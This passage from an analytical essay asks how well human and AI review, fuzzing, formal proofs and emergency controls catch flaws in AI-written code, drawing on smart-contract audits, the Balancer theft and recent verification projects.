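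The 88% therefore measures steering rather than review. Someone who gave five rounds of instructions may have checked only that the program ran, while a security specialist may have read an "autonomous" change line by line. The figure also counts a one-line change the same as a thousand-line one, and it doesn't show how much worse the code would have been if people hadn't stepped in.

Steering an agent can still improve a later review. A person who has corrected the agent several times knows something about what the code is for, and many of the flaws that reviewers miss are mismatches between the code and its purpose. Mansouri thinks an experienced auditor still directs a model's search for flaws better than the model does. But a person who has steered the work is partly its author, and Code4rena's point about confirmation bias applies because they may see in the code what they asked for.

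If models improve, people will presumably steer a smaller share of changes. Teams could use the saved time to review code more closely or to produce more of it. The third step of the argument depends on most teams choosing to produce more, which seems likely where they compete on speed but is not inevitable.

### Flaws that attackers did not select

Thefts are biased evidence for the second step, because incident datasets leave out the audited protocols that nobody robbed. The thefts prove that expert review can fail, but they are little help in estimating how often it does.

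Dedaub's experiment avoids much of this bias because AI agents, not thieves, revealed what the auditors had missed. Combining the auditors' findings with the agents' extra ones gives a miss rate for each severity:

| Severity | Known serious flaws | Missed by the auditors | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| High | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Medium | 53 | 14 | 26% |
| Total | 77 | 16 | 21% |

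The sample is small, and these shares are minimums because the auditors may have missed other flaws too. But two serious misses per audit are enough to support the second step, even without evidence from thefts. The November 2026 contest also supports it, since the best of its 896 entrants missed two of the eight High flaws.

The table also shows that expert auditors missed none of the known critical flaws and few of the high-severity ones. By contrast, most of the ordinary developers in the study by Andreina and colleagues, which reasonably imitated routine approval, found none of the planted flaws. The code and the reviewers differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that routine review may let through severe, simple flaws that an auditor would rarely miss.

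### Fresh code may have easier flaws

Auditors usually receive code after its developers have tested it and sometimes after another firm has audited it. The easy flaws may be gone by then. A routine reviewer of freshly written code has more easy flaws to find, which raises that reviewer's recall. In this invented example, the auditor is better at finding both kinds of flaw:

| | Routine reviewer, fresh code | Auditor, after earlier checks |
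|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws present | 80 | 20 |
| Share of easy flaws found | 80% | 95% |
| Hard flaws present | 20 | 20 |
| Share of hard flaws found | 10% | 40% |
| Recall | 66% | 68% |
| Flaws left | 34 | 13 |

The auditor and the routine reviewer have almost the same recall, although the routine reviewer leaves more than twice as many flaws in the code. The argument from audits therefore works only when both reviews cover the same code. Routine review of AI-written code need not have lower recall than the published audit figures, and a team that measured higher recall would not have shown that its reviewers were better than auditors.

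### What AI authors get wrong

The argument also doesn't show how many flaws AI authors introduce. The interceptor experiment provides one direct comparison with people. The programs by Ron and colleagues' coding agents failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for the students' programs of 1986. The typical AI program was probably better than this average suggests. If the average covers all 48 programs, the worst one accounts for more than half of the failures, and the other 47 averaged about 170 failures per million inputs.

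That is a good result for the agents, but students from 1986 are a low standard. The models may have learned about the task and its common mistakes in training, since Knight and Leveson's work has been public for decades. The experiment also counted wrong answers on random inputs, whereas an attacker picks the input that does the most damage.

AI-written repairs to smart contracts are closer to the code at issue here, and the results are worse. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5's repairs often failed to stop the original attack or blocked ordinary transactions. A team might not notice a repair that left the flaw in place, though it would quickly notice one that stopped the contract from working. Repairing someone else's contract is harder in some ways than writing a new one, because the agent has to work out what the existing code should do.

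A team would need to know the number of serious flaws per thousand lines for people and models doing the same professional task, but neither study reports it. Suppose agents write five times as much code as the team used to, and review misses 50% of serious flaws instead of 20%. By the formula above, the AI-written code would need to have only 8% as many serious flaws per line for the same number to get past review. If it had half as many per line, about six times as many would get past review.

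The February 2026 loss at the lending protocol Moonwell shouldn't count as evidence about AI authors, because the published accounts don't establish who or what wrote the faulty code. A wrong price calculation left Moonwell with $1.78 million in unpaid loans, and Protos called the code "vibe-coded" because the change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell* also blames the AI, but the edits it attributes to Claude are checks and tidying, not the faulty price calculation. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism and said that senior developers could have made the same mistake.

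### Familiar mistakes

Mistakes in AI-written code may be easier to look for, because different agents can make the same one. In the interceptor experiment, many of the agents misread the same requirement about circles. Once someone has noticed a mistake like that, reviewers can search for it in everything the models write, which they can't do with a slip that one programmer makes once. The audit record can't show this advantage because so little of the code in it came from models.

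A shared mistake can spread to thousands of programs before anyone notices it, though, and an AI reviewer with similar tendencies may accept it. Knowing about a kind of flaw also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch it. In the study by Feng and colleagues, most of the flaws that auditors looked for and missed were of well-known types. Knowing about a mistake should improve recall most if someone has written an automatic check for it, and least if a busy reviewer has to remember it.

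All of this concerns accidental flaws, and the record says little about flaws that an author means to hide.

### Tests and explanations on request

A reviewer can ask an AI author what a function is for, why it rounds down or which other parts rely on it, and get an answer within seconds. Auditors often have to work this out from old documentation or wait for a developer to reply. A model can also write tests for any case the reviewer is worried about. Reviewers might therefore get more done in an hour on AI-written code than on code whose author has left the company, which would partly make up for having less time per line.

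If the model understood the task but slipped while writing the code, a test or an explanation may reveal the mistake. If it misunderstood the task, the code, tests and explanation can all contain the same error. An agent that uses the wrong circle in the interceptor program will probably also write a test that expects the wrong circle, and the test will pass. The reviewer may then find the code more convincing than if it had come with no tests.

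Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin, quoted by Rekt, warns that AI is "really good at convincing you that your code is good". Cyfrin would benefit if clients believed this, but the warning fits the experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, in which AI-written reviews steered developers' attention without helping them find more severe problems. An AI's explanations of its own code could steer reviewers' attention in the same way. Reviewers can reduce this risk by working out what the code should do before reading the explanation, although this takes up some of the time the explanation was meant to save.

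### Easier repairs

Most software is easier to repair than a smart contract. A company that finds a flaw in its website can often replace the code the same day, and such a flaw rarely lets a stranger take all the money within minutes. Developers of ordinary software rely on this, and maintainers of the projects that Paina and colleagues studied fixed about seven bugs per project each month. A missed flaw in such a project is often an inconvenience, so losses in DeFi are a poor guide to the losses to expect elsewhere.

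Quick repair doesn't improve the original review, however, and someone has to discover the flaw first, preferably before an attacker does. A theft from a public blockchain is usually obvious within hours, but a company may not notice for months that someone has been copying its customer records, and no patch can make those records private again. The repair is also new code that needs review.

The objection is therefore strong for software whose failures are visible and reversible, but weaker for code that protects secrets, controls machinery or monitors other software. A fault in a monitoring program is especially hard to notice because the program may stop reporting problems, which looks the same as there being no problems to report.

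### How changes shorten the life of a review

An audit report applies only to the code the auditors read. Halborn's *Contracts V2 Updates*, an audit of an earlier version of Moonwell's code, lists the files, commits and pull requests it covers. It excludes third-party libraries, features added with or after the repairs, and any unlisted changes. These terms are normal, and they mean the report starts to go out of date with the next edit.

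How quickly that happens depends on how often the code changes. If a fixed share of the lines, picked at random, changes every week, the share of reviewed lines that remain as the auditors saw them is (1 − weekly share)^weeks:

| Lines changed each week | Unchanged after 4 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 78 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 77% | 46% |
| 5% | 81% | 26% | 2% |
| 10% | 66% | 6% | under 0.1% |

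The last column is for about 18 months, the median age of the closest audit among the exploited contracts that Gattermayer and colleagues classified as in scope. Real edits cluster in a few files, so more of the reviewed code would remain unchanged than the table suggests. But smart contracts tend to change slowly because changing them is difficult and risky. Developers of ordinary software don't have this reason to limit changes, and coding agents make large rewrites easy.

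A conclusion that code is safe can become outdated even faster than the individual lines, because it often depends on several parts of the program. Suppose a function is safe only as long as 20 particular lines stay the same, and 1% of lines change each week. After ten weeks, about 90% of the code is unchanged, but there is only a 13% chance that all 20 lines are. Most edits to those lines would be harmless, but someone would have to check each edit to know whether it was.

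Agents can also change things that, according to OpenZeppelin, audits don't typically examine, such as how a team configures outside services. An agent can therefore change how a system behaves by editing a configuration file, without touching any line the auditors read.

AI reviewers make it affordable to review every change as it arrives, but they still miss many bugs in a single pass, and a reviewer who sees only the edited lines can miss their effect on the rest of the program. For example, a reviewer of the change that made Balancer's rounding dangerous would have had to know that an unedited function elsewhere was safe only with the old scaling factors.

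## What testing, proof and limits on damage add to reading code

To judge the edit that made Balancer's rounding dangerous, a reviewer had to recall a function that the edit didn't change. An automated test doesn't rely on anyone's memory, because it runs the whole program again after each change. A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried, and a limit on withdrawals still helps when the tests and the proof both miss a flaw. People who think reading code is never enough recommend all three, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

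### Fuzzing needs a rule to check

In its April 2021 review of Balancer, Trail of Bits used Echidna, a fuzzer for smart contracts, to find the rounding problems. Echidna tried combinations that a reader is unlikely to work through by hand. Yet the flaw that attackers later used remained in the code for four years.

Part of the reason is that Echidna ran on a version without that flaw, so to find it, someone would have had to run suitable tests again after the developers added exchange rates. Rerunning tests takes little effort, but developers have to update them as the code changes, and Trail of Bits often sees teams write fuzz tests and then stop maintaining them. A fuzzer also shows only that the program broke a rule, not whether anyone could profit from the violation.

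What a fuzzer finds also depends on how it chooses inputs. Suppose a flaw causes a noticeable loss only when a pool's balance is below 100 units. A fuzzer that picks balances evenly between one and a million will pick one that small about once in 10,000 tries. If the loss also requires one particular setting out of 50, the odds fall to one in 500,000. Real fuzzers do better because they try extreme values more often and build on inputs that reached new parts of the program, but they can still miss a rare combination.

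A fuzzer can recognise a crash without help, but a contract that pays out too much finishes normally, so the fuzzer can catch the error only if someone has written down the invariant it violates. Logic bugs in ordinary software pose the same problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes them as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways to find them with language models, and the simplest worked best. AI reading may therefore be most useful where nobody has written the invariants that a fuzzer would need.

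The best direct comparison of fuzzing with AI review comes from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, with BigSleep, a language model system that reviews each day's changes and writes a test for any bug it finds. Google runs both on new V8 code. Between April and September 2026, Fuzzilli filed 316 reports and BigSleep filed 441. After Groß removed duplicates, problems with little effect on security and reports that led to no fix, 37 vulnerabilities remained from Fuzzilli and 45 from BigSleep.

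The two tools' bug reports overlapped on only about 25% of the vulnerabilities. That figure is probably too low, since developers may fix a bug that one tool reports before the other can find it. Groß therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of roughly 60%. Each of the remaining 40% or so could be found by only one tool.

This is good evidence that fuzzing is a useful addition to code review, because the two miss different bugs. The evidence may not apply fully to smart contracts, because Fuzzilli is a specialised tool for JavaScript engines, where many serious bugs cause a crash, whereas a DeFi team has to define what counts as a failure.

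### What a proof covers

Formal verification covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. Someone describes the program and the machine it runs on in mathematical terms, states the property to be proved and lists the assumptions. A person or an AI then writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof checking suits AI particularly well. A model can invent nonsense while looking for a proof, but the checker will reject it and the model can try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. This would remove the shortage of reviewers' time, at least for the proofs themselves.

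Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, tested the idea at scale in October 2026. They started with programs that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already used to test open-source libraries by feeding them arbitrary data and watching for failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team turned the expected outcomes of these tests into properties to prove about the compiled programs. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq accepted them. The proofs show that 239 of these programs, across 123 libraries, exit normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

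Anthropic's formal verification work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian technology site OpenNET. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs and the fuzzers checked for the same failures, so this is unusually clear evidence of what proof adds to testing. Claude fixed bugs along the way, so some of the proofs are about corrected code. The method did not succeed everywhere, and Anthropic also published specifications for programs it could not verify.

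The proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time and use a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processor designs. Most desktop computers and servers use a different family, x86, which is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers the whole run of an x86 program under Linux, so the choice of processor may soon matter less.

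The choice of which property to prove will continue to matter. An image library that returned the wrong picture without reporting an error could satisfy Anthropic's theorem unless the original fuzz test checked the picture. Balancer's flawed calculation also finished normally each time, so a proof that it never crashed could have been correct without preventing the theft.

Even a stronger theorem leaves parts of the software unproven. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a compression library with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GiB returns the original exactly. About 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory flaws, but they did find two problems the theorem didn't cover. One was a bug in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof. The other was a way to disable an archive reader that nobody had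 verified.

Assumptions can also exclude a feature of the program itself. The Ethereum Foundation lists the assumptions behind proofs about SP1, a virtual machine (software that imitates a computer), and one is that SP1's optional memory protection is switched off. The proofs don't cover programs that switch it on, which a user who heard only that SP1 was "formally verified" would not know.

### Miden and the cost of preparation

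Trail of Bits' work on the Miden virtual machine shows how proof can fit into an audit. Miden produces evidence that a program ran correctly, which others can check without rerunning the program. Its core library is written in a new, low-level language that leaves each instruction's inputs and outputs implicit, so even an expert finds the code hard to follow.

The code wasn't finished when Miden asked for the review, which gave the auditors six months to prepare. Dahlgren says the auditors had AI agents build a tool for navigating the code, a decompiler that turns it into something more readable, a static analysis engine, and a model of the machine in Lean. The decompiler alone took more than 100 AI-generated changes over several months. The auditors limited it to the part of the language it could translate correctly, and had agents compare random samples of its output with the original code.

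The Lean model led to 95 machine-checked proofs covering a large part of the core library. Dahlgren credits the new tools in general with exposing the unchecked input that could have let an attacker forge signatures, and mentions the proofs separately. The project is therefore strong evidence for building tools before a review, but weaker evidence that the proofs exposed the flaw. How well the proofs apply to the real machine also depends on how closely the agents' model matches it.

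Few clients can give auditors six months. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) says that an audit of a few weeks can rarely prove anything end to end about the deployed system, partly because the code is still changing and often lacks a precise specification. The firm uses formal methods mainly to look for flaws. Its auditors check each suspicious result against the code to see whether the problem is real or comes from the formal model. They also concentrate their reading on what the model leaves out, such as network code. This seems a sensible way to use a proof that covers only part of a system, though an audit firm has a commercial interest in saying that manual review is still necessary.

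There is some evidence that proof finds flaws that AI reviewers don't. Category Labs, which is verifying the riskiest parts of the Monad blockchain, describes bugs that its verification found and Claude Opus 4.8 missed. The comparison is one-sided because it starts from bugs that verification had already found. Stronger models have also come out since.

### Who checks the specification?

A proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the right one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for Runtime Verification, distinguishes two ways it can be wrong. The model may not match the code, and the stated property may not match what people want. If one AI writes the model, the property and the proof, and nobody reviews the model or the property, either problem can go unnoticed.

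In one example, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of a well-known research paper, which passed every check even though it had little to do with Etcd's actual code. In the same benchmark, descriptions by leading models scored close to 100% for valid syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

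In another example, a mistranslation made a false claim provable. Researchers gave an AI translation system a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the checker would accept a proof of the wrong answer. The researchers also cite a different study in which an AI agent got 89.5% of its mathematical statements to compile, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning.

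Runtime Verification sells help with specifications, so it benefits if clients think they need experts, but its examples come from other people's benchmarks.

Even so, proof can greatly reduce how much people have to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read because Lean checks them. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which state the properties and describe the processor. Reading those would take 260 working days at 100 lines a day, one of the rates estimated earlier for auditors, or 65 days at 400 lines a day. The description of the processor can be reused for other programs, so the next project should need less reading.

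Neither Trail of Bits nor Brener and colleagues mention formal verification of Balancer's code in their accounts of the theft, so these don't show whether anyone had proved a property of its rounding. A proof in early 2021 that scaling never introduced an error would have been correct, because the scaling factors were then whole powers of ten. If the proof had derived that fact about the factors from the code, it would have failed when the developers introduced exchange rates, and the failure would have shown where the problem was, but if it had assumed the fact, it would have continued to pass.

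### What the emergency response at Balancer saved

The Balancer theft was a severe test of monitoring and pausing, because the attackers struck on several blockchains.

The attack began at about 7:40 UTC on 3 November 2025. Within half an hour, according to the crypto newsletter Bankless, one large depositor inactive for three years withdrew $6.5 million, so news had presumably spread. By 10:12, Bloomberg Law had reported that two security companies had flagged the theft, that money was still leaving, and that Balancer's staff were investigating. Rekt's *Balancer* puts the official confirmation more than eight hours into the attack. That can't have been Balancer's first acknowledgement, though it may have been the first detailed one.

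Balancer's staff could not stop all the losses by freezing pools. SecurityWeek, a news site that quotes the company's statements, reports that the attack mainly hit older pools that were "out of the pause window", the period in which administrators could freeze them. Such time limits presumably exist to assure depositors that nobody can hold their money indefinitely. Here, the limit meant that the pause protected newer pools but not those exposed to the flaw for longest.

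The figures below are from two reports by AMBCrypto, a trade news site, one of which covers Balancer's preliminary report.

| Response | Amount | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the newer pools | $19.3 million protected | People with authority over the pools |
| Taking back tokens issued by StakeWise | about $20.9 million recovered | StakeWise's own administrators |
| Halting and changing the Berachain blockchain | $12.8 million recovered | The operators of that blockchain |
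| Intervention by friendly hackers | $4.6 million recovered | Outsiders who reached some of the money before the attackers |

The three recoveries add up to about $38 million, or 30% of the early loss estimate of $128 million. BlockSec's later total of $45 million probably includes money recovered afterwards. StakeWise recovered all of one stolen token and 73.5% of another.

Most of the recovered money therefore came back because others used powers that Balancer did not have. Berachain's operators stopped their network about two hours into the attack. On other blockchains, according to Rekt, operators froze the attackers' addresses or refused to process their transactions. A protocol can't count on such help. A smaller theft might not have persuaded anyone to stop a blockchain, and StakeWise could help only because of how it had designed its own tokens.

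### Limits, delays and the people who control them

Without a limit on how fast money can leave a protocol, monitoring is of little use against a theft that takes a single transaction, because everything could be gone before the first alert. Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and lets no more than 5% of that leave in any 60 minutes. If the staff pause it after half an hour, the attackers can have taken at most $5 million. If the staff need two and a half hours, the attackers can use three hourly allowances and take up to $15 million.

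The same cap applies to honest depositors. If the owners of 40% of the money try to withdraw it after hearing of an attack, they will use up eight hourly allowances, and the attackers will compete with them for each one. An exchange whose customers normally trade half of its holdings in a day can't use a cap this tight. Caps suit services where money usually moves slowly, such as lending and some bridges.

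A delay before sensitive changes take effect protects mainly against stolen administrator keys. It gives people time to notice a malicious upgrade and cancel it or withdraw their money, but only if somebody is watching. The delay also holds up legitimate fixes unless the protocol has a faster route for emergencies, and that route needs its own protection.

The most serious objection to pausing is that it brings back the trusted operators that DeFi was meant to do without. Stolen keys are already among the largest causes of loss, and whoever holds a powerful key can be robbed, deceived or pressured. If the key can only pause the protocol, a thief can cause disruption but can't take the deposits. If it can also upgrade the contracts, the emergency control may be more dangerous than the flaws it is meant to contain.

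Emergency controls are also unlikely to help much if the operators have never practised using them.

### Looking again before the thieves do

Repeated review and bug bounties may reveal a flaw while there is still time to limit the damage. For example, Blockworks' *Balancer pools exploited after last week’s vulnerability reveal* reports that an earlier flaw in the same version of Balancer became known about a week before anyone exploited it. Balancer asked depositors to withdraw, and most of the money had left the affected pools by the time an attacker took about $900,000. The public warning may also have helped the attacker, but nobody could edit the contracts, so Balancer could only warn depositors or hope that nobody else would notice the flaw.

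Bounties open this kind of search to strangers and cost little if nobody finds anything. Like contests, though, they don't oblige anyone to read a particular file, and the average reward is small compared with what a thief could take from a large protocol.

Rereading unchanged code makes sense because reviewers can improve. In Dedaub's experiment, the typical AI agent's recall on the same Solidity contracts nearly doubled in about four months. A team that relied only on the first report would have missed that improvement.

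### Which measures work outside blockchains

Fuzzing and proof work on any software, and most of the recent evidence for them comes from ordinary programs. Smart contracts are in some ways easier to prove things about because they are small. Ordinary software also has counterparts to the measures that limit damage in smart contracts, but these counterparts work differently.

| Measure | Counterpart in ordinary software | Main difference |
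|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Logs and alerts | Outsiders can watch a public blockchain but not a company's servers |
| Pausing | Switching off a feature or restoring an earlier version | The operator usually has this power already |
| Withdrawal limits | Caps on spending or on how much data a program can export | Harm that doesn't pass through a countable channel escapes the cap |
| Delays | Releasing a change to a few users first | Rare conditions may not arise among those few |
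| Recovering funds | Restoring from backup | Nobody can take back copied data |

A company that runs AI-written code on its own servers can stop the program without asking anyone, which is a large advantage over Balancer. Its disadvantage is that no outside security firm will see its data leaving and raise the alarm. Stopping software that runs on customers' devices or controls machinery may be dangerous or impossible.

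Ordinary software also depends on repair, and repair is slower than discovery. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. The true share is probably higher, because some disclosures were recent and maintainers may have repaired others without reporting it. But it would have to be much higher to suggest that repair is keeping up.

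In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested whether two leading models of mid-2026 could patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did, and the models rarely succeeded. Some patches closed only some of the routes, and others passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, but a team that relies on AI for repairs needs tests that the program does what it should, as well as a test that the known attack now fails.
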